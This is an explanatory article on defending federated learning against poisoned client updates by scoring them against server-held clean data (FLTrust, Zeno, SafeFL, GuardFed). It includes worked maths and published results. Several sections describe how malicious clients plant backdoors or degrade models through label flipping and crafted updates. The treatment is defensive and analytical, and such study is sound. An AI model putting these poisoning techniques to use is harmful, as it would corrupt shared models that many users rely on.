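# Scoring federated client updates against data held by the server

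## Federated training, poisoned updates and the server's own data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines these changes into a new version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo collections as their main examples. Google later used it for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, and the bank WeBank used it to predict credit risk, as Cao, Fang and colleagues reported in *FLTrust* (2020).

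The arrangement protects the clients' data, but it also prevents the server from checking that a client trained honestly, because the server receives only a change to the model and cannot see the examples behind it. Some defences therefore give the server a small clean dataset of its own, which it can use to judge the clients' updates.

### One round of training

A model in this setting is a long list of numbers, its parameters. One of the small image classifiers that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 of them. Training means adjusting the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers on a set of examples fall from the correct ones. Federated training does this in rounds:

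1. The server sends the current parameters $w$ to all clients, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each selected client $i$ starts from $w$ and trains on its own dataset $D_i$ by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters would lower the loss on that batch fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats. It ends with parameters $w_i$ and returns the client update $g_i = w_i - w$.
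3. The server aggregates the client updates into one update $g$ and moves the shared model: $w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a step size that the server sets.

Everything that follows turns on the aggregation in the third step. McMahan and colleagues used a plain weighted average, which they named Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the number of examples that client $i$ holds and $N$ is the total over the $n$ clients taking part. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their updates get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Because each client takes many training steps before it reports, FedAvg needs fewer rounds than a scheme in which clients report after every step. McMahan and colleagues measured a 10- to 100-fold reduction in rounds, which matters when clients are phones on slow connections.

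### Why one client can control an average

Suppose ten clients hold equally large datasets and the model has a single parameter. Nine clients send an update of +1. If the tenth does the same, the average is 1. If the tenth sends −109, the average is −10, and the model moves far in the wrong direction even though the other nine clients were honest. The tenth client can produce any other average in the same way, because averaging doesn't limit how much one update can contribute. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single client can make a weighted average equal any vector it chooses, whatever fixed non-zero weights the server uses.

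The proof allows the malicious client to know what everyone else is sending, and *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes replacing the shared model outright through very large updates as less realistic in practice. Very large updates are also easy to spot. But *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) points out that moderately sized malicious updates, which are hard to detect, can still do significant damage, so capping update size is not a complete defence.

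### What the attacks aim at

A malicious client can send the server any update. Older papers use the terms Byzantine or faulty workers, which come from distributed computing and also cover crashed machines and corrupted messages. An attacker can obtain malicious clients by taking over real devices or registering fake ones. It can then corrupt the training data on those clients, for instance by mislabelling examples, or alter the updates directly. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, found that corrupting the data had limited success against servers with some defence, and that altering the updates did much more harm.

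An untargeted attack is meant to make the shared model wrong on ordinary inputs. Its success is measured by the test error rate, the share of held-out examples that the model gets wrong. Cao and colleagues ran such attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Under FedAvg, the test error rate was 0.16 without an attack and 0.81 with one, even though that attack was designed to defeat other aggregation rules.

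A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as images that carry a particular small pattern, while ordinary accuracy stays normal. Its measure is the attack success rate, the share of the chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a single poisoned round was enough to give the shared model high accuracy on the backdoor task. (Many papers, Cao and colleagues' among them, file backdoors under "targeted attacks"; *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) lists the two separately.)

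Test error alone is a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues recorded an attack success rate of 1.00 under FedAvg with a test error of 0.02, compared with 0.04 when there was no attack. Anyone monitoring accuracy would have seen a slight improvement. The success rate can also mislead on its own. On CIFAR-10 the same type of attack again reached 1.00, but with a test error of 0.90, which is exactly what a model would score if it answered "bird", the attacker's chosen label, for every picture. A server would notice at once that such a model was ruined.

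### Updates as vectors

A client update has one number for each parameter, so it is a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length. In a model with two parameters, the update (3, 4) raises the first by 3 and the second by 4, and its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors agree in direction:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

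Cosine similarity ignores length. Multiplying (4, 3) by ten gives (40, 30), whose cosine similarity with (3, 4) is still 0.96. The straight-line distance from (3, 4) to (40, 30) is about 45, but the distance from (3, 4) to its reverse, (−3, −4), is only 10. If (3, 4) is the honest update, a defence based only on distance would therefore score the update that undoes it above (40, 30), and a defence based only on cosine similarity would not penalise (40, 30) for being ten times too long. Attackers control both the direction and the length of their updates, so a defence has to deal with both.

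### Honest clients that differ

Honest updates also differ from one another, because honest clients hold different data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's data are a random draw from the same pool, and non-IID if the distribution varies from client to client. McMahan and colleagues regard non-IID data as a defining feature of federated learning, since the data on a phone reflect one person's habits. To test an extreme case, they sorted MNIST by digit and divided it so that most of their 100 clients held images of only two digits. FedAvg still worked, but in one configuration it took 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 on IID data.

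Experiments on defences commonly split the training data among clients with an adjustable degree of skew. For a task with $M$ classes, the experimenter divides the clients at random into $M$ groups. A training example of class $l$ goes to group $l$ with probability $q$, and to each of the other groups with probability $(1-q)/(M-1)$. Within the group, it goes to a client picked at random. With $q = 1/M$ every group is equally likely and the data are IID; a larger $q$ means more skew. Cao and colleagues give the example of MNIST with 100 clients in ten groups and $q = 0.5$. An image of a five goes to group 5 with probability 0.5 and to each of the other groups with probability about 0.056, so roughly half of the images held by a client in group 5 are fives.

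The split varies only the mix of classes, so a five looks much the same whichever client receives it. Real clients also differ in handwriting, cameras or accents, so results on naturally divided data deserve extra weight. Cao and colleagues also used one such dataset, smartphone motion recordings from 30 people, and treated each person as a client.

### Comparing clients only with each other

The best-known defences look for updates that differ from the rest. Under Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, the server sums the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious clients it wants to withstand, and adopts the single update with the smallest total. Yin and colleagues analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value among the clients, while the trimmed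 mean discards a set number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. All of these rules need an honest majority. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, which allows at most 48 malicious clients in 100. The trimmed mean has to discard at least as many values at each end as there are malicious clients, which is impossible once they make up half. The limit is general, because if half the clients pull one way and half the other, the updates alone cannot show which half is honest. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the highest attainable breakdown point, the smallest share of bad updates that can make a rule fail, at one half "without additional knowledge about the data".

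Non-IID data cause trouble well below that limit. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example in which an odd number of clients hold values that alternate between +1 and −1. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1, even with no attacker, because they must return a value that some client holds. The paper also reports two experiments on MNIST. The first has 20 honest clients and a dataset in which some digits are much rarer than others. The second has balanced data and 25 clients, five of which are malicious and try to give one honest client more than its share of influence. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent.

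| Rule | No attack, IID | No attack, non-IID | 20% malicious, IID | 20% malicious, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 93.16 | 91.53 |

In the second column, the model trained with the median had in effect learned only the most common digits, since clients with rare data look like outliers. Under attack, Krum and the median did worse than no defence, though this attack sends nothing extreme, and a large malicious update would have reversed the order. Centred clipping (last row), which limits how far any one update can pull the result away from a starting guess, did nearly as well as the average in both tests, so these failures don't apply to every defence. Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that Krum and the median improve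 if the server first averages the updates in small random groups. However, one malicious client then contaminates its whole group. Wang and colleagues calculate that with groups of two, a rule that withstood up to half of clients being malicious may withstand only a quarter.

Attacks designed for a particular rule do more damage. Fang and colleagues raised the error of a model trained with Krum on MNIST from 0.11 to 0.75. In Cao and colleagues' experiments with 20% malicious clients and $q = 0.5$, such an attack raised the median's error from 0.06 to 0.43. Cao and colleagues let the attacker know every client's data and updates, which Fang and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the threat. Both results are consistent with the mathematical guarantees for these rules, which bound the error only up to a constant factor. Fang and colleagues argue that this constant makes a great difference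 in practice.

### A reference that no client controls

Cao and colleagues blame these failures on the lack of a "root of trust". Any client might be malicious, so the server cannot use one client's update as the standard for the others. It can instead collect a small clean dataset itself, called a root dataset. Methods that only evaluate models on such data usually call it a validation dataset. Clients cannot alter this data or shift a reference computed from it, however many of them are malicious. This let Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, replace the assumption of an honest majority with a much weaker one, that at least one client is honest.

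The server can use its data to measure the loss that each update leads to, as in Zeno. It can remove updates according to their effect on the combined model's error or loss, as Fang and colleagues tried. Or it can compute its own update by training on the root dataset and compare its direction with that of each client update, as in FLTrust.

These methods all need the server to hold suitable data, which may be hard to get. McMahan and colleagues wanted federated learning because the data on people's devices are unlike anything a company can easily gather; people write chat messages differently from Wikipedia articles, for example. Karimireddy and colleagues go further and reject several earlier defences of this kind, including Zeno, as inapplicable to standard federated learning because, they say, these defences require the server to hold the entire training dataset. Cao and colleagues respond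 that judging updates takes far less data than training a model. On MNIST, their server reached a test error of 0.21 using 100 root examples and nothing from the clients, and 0.05 when it used the same examples to weigh the clients' updates.

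## Getting clean data for the server

A root dataset has to be clean and resemble the clients' training data. The server cannot simply ask the clients for examples, because that would give up their privacy and a malicious client could submit bad examples as easily as bad updates. Instead, people can write and label new examples, the developer may already have some from an earlier stage of training, a trusted outsider may supply them, or the server can generate them.

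### Collecting and labelling by hand

The most direct way to get clean data is to pay people to produce it. Cao and colleagues suggest that, for digit recognition, the service provider can hire workers to label some digits, and it can usually afford to because FLTrust needs only about 100 examples. Citing a 2017 Google blog post, they also say that Google had its employees type on its Android keyboard to create the root dataset for next-word prediction. "Root dataset" is their own term, though, so the example shows at most that a company gathered clean data this way, not that it scored client updates against the data.

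The cost depends on who can label the data. Anyone can label a handwritten digit in a second or two. One of the six datasets in Cao and colleagues' experiments consists of microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue in eight classes. A company that wanted 100 new images like these would need tissue samples and a pathologist.

Hand collection also assumes that the people who produce the data behave like the clients. Employees who know that they are producing test data may type differently from customers writing to their families, and a keyboard company's staff may not cover all the languages and dialects of its users. Cao and colleagues' main experiments avoid this problem, because nobody collected anything by hand. They drew the root examples at random from the clients' own clean data and then removed those examples from the clients' training sets. The root dataset therefore matched the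 clients' data by construction, which a real one rarely will. (They also tested root datasets with too many examples of one class, the subject of a later section.)

### How many examples are enough

Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on MNIST, with $q = 0.5$ and 20 malicious clients among 100. They concluded that 100 examples were enough. At that size, FLTrust's test error under each untargeted attack was 0.05 or 0.06, compared with 0.04 for FedAvg with no attack, and the backdoor's attack success rate was close to 0. Larger root datasets lowered the test error and the attack success rate only slightly. They then used 100 examples for all six datasets. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust had a test error of 0.18 without an attack and at most 0.20 with one, compared with 0.16 for FedAvg without an attack. Each client in the MNIST experiments held about 600 images,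 roughly six times as many as the root dataset.

The theory gives a much less comfortable answer. Cao and colleagues prove that FLTrust's model stays within a bounded distance of the best possible model, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks do not have, and a root dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. After long training, the bound on the distance is proportional to $\Delta_1/\rho$, where $\rho$ describes how quickly training converges and

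$$\Delta_1 = \sigma_1 \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\ln(3/\delta) + d \ln 6)}{|D_0|}}$$

Here $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples, $d$ is the number of model parameters, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $\sigma_1$ measures how much the direction of training varies with the data. Quadrupling the root dataset halves $\Delta_1$. But $\Delta_1$ also grows with $d$, and even the smallest model in the experiments, a simple classifier for smartphone motion recordings, has about 3,400 parameters. With 100 root examples, its $\Delta_1$ is about 11 times $\sigma_1$. Reducing it to $\sigma_1$ would take about 12,000 examples, more than the 10,299 in the whole motion dataset. The formula supports using more root data, but it doesn't explain why 100 examples worked, so the evidence for that number is only experimental.

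Those experiments all used tasks with six to ten classes. A random sample of 100 from a ten-class task contains about ten examples of each class and almost certainly misses none. With 100 equally common classes, the same sample size would miss about 37 of them, and the server would have no examples of those classes to judge an update with. For tasks with more classes, the number of examples per class is a safer guide than the total.

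### Keeping data from an earlier stage of training

Many developers first train a model centrally on data they own, then use federated learning to adapt it to data they cannot collect. They can set aside part of the central data as a root dataset with almost no extra effort.

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), a tutorial for a summer school on federated learning, tested this route. In a central stage, Perifanis and Pavlidis took a small image classifier that others had trained on public photographs and trained it further on 40,000 doodles in ten classes from Quick, Draw!, a public collection from an online drawing game. The model then classified 97.50% of unseen doodles correctly. In the federated stage, ten clients with different mixes of classes trained only the model's last layer, 12,810 of its 970,762 parameters, for 50 rounds. The server kept 1,000 doodles from the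 central stage, 100 per class, as the root dataset. In each round it trained its own copy of the last layer on them, by the same procedure as the clients, and used the result to weight the clients' updates as in FLTrust.

Perifanis and Pavlidis tried two attacks. In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients mislabelled their own circles to make the model classify circles as donuts. The backdoor attack aimed to make the model classify any doodle with a small pattern in one corner as a donut. The table gives the attack success rate after 50 rounds and malicious clients' share of the total weight in the average, both as percentages.

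| Attack | Malicious clients | Success, FedAvg | Success, FLTrust | Malicious weight, FedAvg | Malicious weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 3 of 10 | 12.60 | 0.80 | 34.3 | 19.0 |
| Label flipping | 5 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50.1 | 39.8 |
| Label flipping | all | 97.80 | 97.80 | 100 | 100 |
| Backdoor | 3 of 10 | 21.87 | 1.76 | 34.3 | 18.2 |
| Backdoor | 5 of 10 | 31.27 | 4.02 | 50.1 | 26.6 |
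| Backdoor | all | 54.71 | 50.20 | 100 | 100 |

Five label-flipping clients did no damage even against FedAvg, while three did some, because the three happened to hold 64% of all circles and the five only 21%. The number of malicious clients is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength when clients hold different data.

FLTrust gave every client a positive trust score in every round of these runs, so it never rejected anyone. The scores averaged 0.38 to 0.43 for honest clients and 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious ones. The defence worked by giving malicious clients less weight and by cutting every update to the length of the server's own. This slowed the backdoor but did not stop it. With five malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was still rising, from 3.00% at round 40 to 4.02% at round 50. When every client was malicious, the defence could only shift weight from one poisoned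 update to another. Without attackers, FLTrust did not measurably reduce accuracy, and it added about 6% to the running time.

The conditions favoured the defence, as Perifanis and Pavlidis acknowledge. The root examples came from the same pool as the images used to measure the model's accuracy, each configuration ran only once, and the attackers did not adapt to FLTrust. The clients also held the doodles that were hardest for the central model, while the test images were ordinary ones. The 97.6% accuracy therefore shows that the model still recognised ordinary doodles, but not how much it learned from the clients' unusual ones, which is the reason for having a federated stage.

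Reusing the central training data can cause two problems. If the developer gathered the data carelessly, the starting model and the reference will contain the same errors, so comparing them will not expose those errors. The model may also have little left to learn from examples it was trained on, and the server update could then become small and erratic. Under FLTrust, the length of that update sets the length of every client's contribution. A developer can avoid the second problem by reserving the root examples before central training starts.

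### Relying on trusted parties

A server with no data of its own can get validation data from a trusted third party, or from some trusted clients that add noise to hide personal details before uploading their examples. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta suggest both options for Zeno++, their later method for clients that report at different times.

Getting data from a third party, such as a hospital association or a public archive, costs little if it already holds suitable data, but these data, like hand-collected examples, may not resemble the clients' data. Data from trusted clients should resemble the other clients' data more closely. However, adding enough noise to protect a person's privacy also distorts the examples, so the server has to trade privacy against the quality of its reference data. The server must also know which clients to trust, and an attacker who takes over a trusted client's device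 can corrupt the data that the server uses to judge the other clients.

The server can also ask clients to test the model on their own real data, so no examples leave a client. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), a defence against backdoors, the server combines the updates and sends the new model to a randomly chosen group of clients. Each client compares the model's errors on its data, class by class, with those of recently accepted models, and votes to accept or reject the new model. The server discards it if enough clients vote to reject.

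The drawback is that malicious clients can vote too. Suppose the server discards a model when at least $v$ of $k$ validators reject it, and $m$ of the validators are malicious. To stop the malicious validators from blocking every round, $v$ must be larger than $m$. For the honest validators to be able to reject a bad model on their own, $v$ must be at most $k - m$. Both conditions can hold only if $m$ is less than half of $k$. Server data had removed the need for an honest majority, but voting requires one among the validators. Randomly selected validators will sometimes lack that majority. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten validators, at least five of the ten will be malicious in about one round in 40.

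Voting on the combined model can also waste honest clients' work, because a rejection discards the whole round without identifying who caused the problem. Voting is therefore better suited to servers that only need to stop bad models than to servers that score individual updates.

### Synthetic data from early global models

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, object that a server cannot know the distribution of data that never leave the clients' devices, and so cannot assemble a dataset that matches them. Their method, SafeFL, has the server construct artificial examples from something it already has, the sequence of global models from the early rounds. It works as follows:

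1. For the first 25 rounds (30 on two of the five datasets), the server groups the clients' models by similarity, using a standard clustering method. It averages only the largest group and saves the resulting global model.
2. It creates 100 placeholder examples, each with an input and a label.
3. It picks a saved model at random, say the one from round 4, and trains a copy of it for 15 steps on the placeholders. It then measures how far the result lies from the model that it saved 15 rounds later, in round 19.
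4. It changes the inputs and labels of the placeholders slightly so as to reduce this distance. Then it returns to step 3, and repeats the cycle 5,000 times on CIFAR-10.
5. In every later round, it computes the loss of each client's model on the finished examples.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 look for inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ that solve

$$\min_{X, Y} \|\hat{w} - w^{\alpha+\Delta}\|^2$$

where $w^{\alpha}$ is the saved model that the server picked, $\hat{w}$ is the result of training it on $X$ and $Y$ for $\Delta$ steps, and $w^{\alpha+\Delta}$ is the model from $\Delta$ rounds later. Training on the finished examples should then move a model roughly as real federated training did. The examples don't need to look like the clients' data. Dou and colleagues ask only that honest and malicious models perform differently on them.

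SafeFL has two versions. The first rejects every client whose loss is above the median and gives more weight to the remaining clients with lower losses. The second groups clients with similar losses and averages the models in the largest group, so it doesn't have to reject half of the clients when all are honest.

This route needs no outside data, but it takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, the server runs 5,000 cycles of 15 training steps, or 75,000 steps in total, and also has to work out how each placeholder affected the result. Privacy also remains a concern, because the server extracts training examples from models trained on private data. Perifanis and Pavlidis tried a related form of extraction on their doodle classifier. From a single client's update, they recovered the full list of classes that client held. From the average of five or more clients' updates, their estimates of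 the number of examples per class were worse than an uninformed guess, and the reconstructed images looked like typical members of a class, not anyone's actual drawings. This is reassuring for SafeFL, which works from averages over many clients, but Perifanis and Pavlidis studied updates to only one layer and warn that updates to the full model are known to leak considerably more.

Poisoning in the early rounds can carry over into the synthetic data, because the server fits the examples to whatever path the saved models took. The only protection is the clustering in step 1, which relies on the honest clients forming the largest group. An honest majority does not guarantee this. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are malicious and send similar models, while the 70 honest clients, whose data differ, split into three groups of 23 or 24. The malicious group is then the largest, and the server builds its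 reference from it. The server builds the examples only once, so an error at this stage affects every later round.

The safeguard worked in Dou and colleagues' tests. By default, 30% of clients were malicious and attacked in every round, including the early ones. The second version of SafeFL correctly classified between 94% and 100% of clients on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that is naturally divided unevenly among clients. Dou and colleagues also tested FLTrust as a detector by flagging every client with a non-positive trust score, and it classified 70% to 88% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10. That comparison is a little unfair to FLTrust, which was designed to weight updates, not classify clients.

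Some of the published figures are inconsistent, however. Dou and colleagues state that the median version rejects half of the clients in every round. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, it must reject at least 20 honest ones, so it cannot classify more than 80% correctly. Yet they report 90% on CIFAR-10 under one untargeted attack. With no attackers, the rule should score about 50%, but they report 94%. Their false positive and false negative rates match their accuracy figures only if the two columns are swapped. These inconsistencies don't refute the method, but they are a good reason to test SafeFL independently before relying on the reported numbers.

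### Synthetic data from a small real sample

If the server can get a few real examples but not enough, it can use them as a seed for more. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, do this for tables of personal records, where each row is a person and each column an attribute such as age or income. They use a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that treats the distribution of each column separately from the relationships between columns:

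1. For each value, the server finds the share of the seed sample at or below it. An income at the 84th percentile of the seed becomes 0.84.
2. It converts this share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, $z = \Phi^{-1}(F(x))$, where $F$ gives the share for that column and $\Phi$ the share of the bell curve below a point. The value 0.84 becomes about 1.0.
3. It computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the converted columns, which records how strongly they rise and fall together.
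4. It draws new rows at random from a bell curve in many dimensions with covariance $\Sigma$.
5. It converts each drawn value back, $\tilde{x} = F^{-1}(\Phi(\tilde{z}))$. A draw of −0.5 corresponds to a share of 0.31, so the new person receives the income at the 31st percentile of the seed.

In the experiments, the server held 1% of the original training data and generated another 4%. It used the enlarged dataset in two ways. First, it trained a reference model and computed the cosine similarity between each client update and the reference update, with negative values set to zero, as in FLTrust. Second, it measured how unequally each client's model treated two groups, such as men and women, because Li and colleagues were also concerned with attackers who falsify such attributes to make the shared model unfair. The trust score combines the two:

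$$\text{Trust}_n = \max(0, \cos(g_n, g_s)) \cdot e^{-\tau \cdot \text{Fair}_n}$$

Here $g_n$ is client $n$'s update and $g_s$ is the reference update. $\text{Fair}_n$ is the difference in the client model's true positive rate between the two groups, and $\tau$ sets how heavily the server penalizes that difference. The server averages the updates whose scores exceed a threshold.

Li and colleagues tested GuardFed on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, with 20% malicious clients who attacked both accuracy and fairness. On evenly distributed data, the attack reduced FedAvg's accuracy from 65.55% to 55.82%, while GuardFed reached 65.49%. The median reached 65.81% without any server data, so the server's dataset brought no advantage in accuracy. GuardFed was fairer, with a difference between the groups of 0.044, compared with 0.165 for the median and 0.196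 for FLTrust. These comparisons don't separate the effects of the synthetic 4%, the real 1% and the fairness term in the score.

The copula always carries over the biases of an unrepresentative seed. Step 5 looks up values in the seed's own distribution, so an occupation missing from the seed is also missing from the synthetic rows, and the relationships between columns come from the seed alone. If the seed has ten women with a positive outcome, the enlarged dataset may have around fifty, but it holds no more information about such women than the original ten. Using a single matrix $\Sigma$ for the whole table also blurs any relationship that holds in one group and not in another, which matters in a method meant to detect unequal treatment. False records in the seed carry over in the same way. The synthetic rows make the reference smoother but no more accurate about the clients, and the server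 still has to obtain the real 1% by one of the other routes.

### When the root dataset is poisoned

Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned. They say this could happen if the server collects its examples from the internet or if an insider tampers with them. Their guarantee for any number of malicious clients gives no protection here, because it assumes clean root data. An attacker who controls the root dataset can change the standard by which the server scores every client, rather than competing with honest clients for influence as malicious clients do.

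A small root dataset is easier to poison, but the poisoning is also easier to find. In a random sample of 100 digits, ten wrong labels can amount to an entire class, and the server would then score honest clients' updates on that digit against a false reference. But two people can each check 100 images quickly. Cao and colleagues recommend that the service provider ask its own employees to produce and label the examples. That removes the risk from the internet but not from insiders, so someone who didn't produce the data should check it.

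Synthetic examples are harder to inspect. A reviewer can check generated income records for absurd values, but SafeFL's examples need not resemble anything real, so a strange appearance doesn't indicate a problem. The server has to check the process that generated them instead, starting with the early rounds.

Cao and colleagues also raise the idea of a root dataset with several levels of trust, in which the subsets the server trusts most have the most influence. A server could then combine 100 hand-checked examples with a larger set from a less certain source. They leave the idea to future work.

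## Ranking updates by how much they reduce loss: Zeno

Before accepting any client updates, a server using Zeno applies each one to a copy of the model, measures the loss on a few clean examples, and ranks the updates by how much they reduce that loss. Xie and colleagues presented the method at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in June 2019.

Zeno is designed for training in which every client reports after a single step. Each client computes the gradient $u$ of the loss on one batch of its data and sends it to the server. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the server moves the model the opposite way, from $x$ to $x - \gamma u$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The client update, as earlier sections used the term, is therefore $-\gamma u$.

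### The descent score

Zeno gives each update a descent score:

$$\text{Score}(u, x) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho\,\|u\|^2$$

Here $f_r$ is the average loss on a small sample of clean examples. The difference between the first two terms estimates how far the loss would fall if the server applied $u$ alone. The last term is a penalty equal to the squared length of $u$ times a small constant $\rho$.

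A model with two parameters shows what the penalty does. Let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$ and the current model be $x = (2, 0)$, where the loss is 2 and the true gradient is (2, 0). Let $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.0005$, as in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. An honest client that sends (2, 0) would move the model to (1.8, 0), where the loss is 1.62. The loss falls by 0.38 and the penalty is 0.002, so the score is 0.378. A client that sends (38, 0) would overshoot to (−1.8, 0), where the loss is also 1.62, but its penalty is 0.722, so its score is −0.342. Xie and colleagues prefer the shorter update because, even if it is malicious, a small change does less harm and honest updates can cancel it more easily.

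If the penalty is too large, the score can rank useless updates above honest ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, the honest update (2, 0) would score −0.02, below the 0 that a client would get for sending only zeros.

A server that receives whole client updates, as in FedAvg, can score them the same way by adding each one to the current model. It then has to replace the weight $\rho$ with $\rho/\gamma^2$, which is 0.05 in this example, because the client update is $\gamma$ times as long as $u$.

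### Dropping the lowest scores

In each round, the server does the following:

1. It sends the current model to all $m$ clients and waits until all $m$ updates have arrived.
2. It draws a fresh sample of clean examples for $f_r$.
3. It scores every update and sorts them by score.
4. It drops the $b$ updates with the lowest scores, averages the other $m - b$ and moves the model by the result.

The server chooses $b$ in advance. It must be smaller than $m$ and at least as large as $q$, the number of malicious clients.

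The server draws the sample only after the updates arrive, so that no client can tailor its update to the sample. A malicious client that knew which four photographs the server would use could send an update that lowered the loss on those four and raised it on everything else. Under Zeno, an attacker may know the general distribution of the data, but can't know which examples the server will pick.

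The table applies the score to four clients in the two-parameter example. To keep the arithmetic simple, the server here measures the true loss exactly.

| Client | Update $u$ | Model after $u$ alone | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.620 | 0.378 |
| Honest | (1.5, 1) | (1.85, −0.1) | 1.716 | 0.282 |
| Malicious | (−0.2, 0) | (2.02, 0) | 2.040 | −0.040 |
| Malicious | (−20, 0) | (4, 0) | 8.000 | −6.200 |

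A plain average of all four updates is (−4.175, 0.25), which would raise the loss from 2 to 2.92. With $b = 2$, the server drops both malicious updates and averages the honest ones to (1.75, 0.5), and the loss falls to 1.667. With $b = 1$, it drops only (−20, 0) and keeps the small harmful update, so the average becomes (1.1, 0.333) and the loss falls only to 1.787.

The surviving update did little damage because it was small. If both malicious clients had sent (−20, 0), a server with $b = 1$ would have kept one of those updates. The average would have been (−5.5, 0.333) and the loss would have risen to 3.25. Zeno always keeps $m - b$ updates, however low their scores, so a server that sets $b$ below $q$ accepts at least $q - b$ malicious updates in every round.

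### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If all the updates are ranked by score, and the honest ones are also ranked separately, the update in third place overall must score at least as high as the third-best honest update, because otherwise three honest updates would rank above it. The same holds for every place down to $m - q$, the number of honest clients. Since $b$ is at least $q$, the server keeps only updates in those places. It therefore keeps a malicious update only if that update scores at least as high as some honest one, whether or not most clients are honest.

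Xie and colleagues turn this into a bound on the loss under three assumptions:

- The evaluation loss is unbiased. Averaged over all the samples that the server might draw, $f_r(x)$ equals $F(x)$, the loss over the whole data distribution.
- The loss is smooth. A constant $L$ limits how sharply it can curve upwards, and a constant $\mu$ limits how sharply it can curve downwards. For a neural network $\mu$ is negative.
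- The honest gradients have a variance of at most $V$ and a mean squared length of at most $G$.

If $\gamma \le 1/L$ and $\rho = \beta\gamma^2/2$ for some $\beta > \max(0, -\mu)$, the theorem states that one round with the aggregated update $\bar{v}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[F(x - \gamma\bar{v})] - F(x) \le \gamma\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla F(x)\|^2 + C\,V + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma\,G\,(L+\beta)\right)$$

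where $C = (b-q+1)(m-q)/(m-b)^2$. The left side is the expected change in the loss. Inside the brackets on the right, the first term is the progress, which is larger where the slope is steeper. The middle term is how much noise in the honest gradients can add to the loss, given how many updates the server dropped. The last term is how much the finite step size can add.

If the server trains for $T$ rounds with $\gamma = 1/(L\sqrt{T})$, two terms bound the average squared slope of the loss during training. One shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, as in training without faults. The other is proportional to $(b-q+1)(m-q)/(m-b)^2$ and doesn't shrink with more training. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model reaches a region where the loss is fairly flat, and the second term determines how flat.

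Xie and colleagues set $\rho = 0.0005$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, which gives $\beta = 0.1$, so the theorem covers their experiments only if the network's loss hardly curves downwards anywhere. They acknowledge that non-convex problems need a larger $\rho$ in theory, but recommend a small one in practice because they assume the loss is convex near the current model.

### Choosing how many updates to drop

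The error factor $(b-q+1)(m-q)/(m-b)^2$ shows how the guarantee depends on $b$. With 20 clients, 12 of them malicious, it takes these values:

| $b$ | Updates kept | Honest updates dropped, at least | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 13 | 7 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 14 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 19 | 1 | 7 | 64 |

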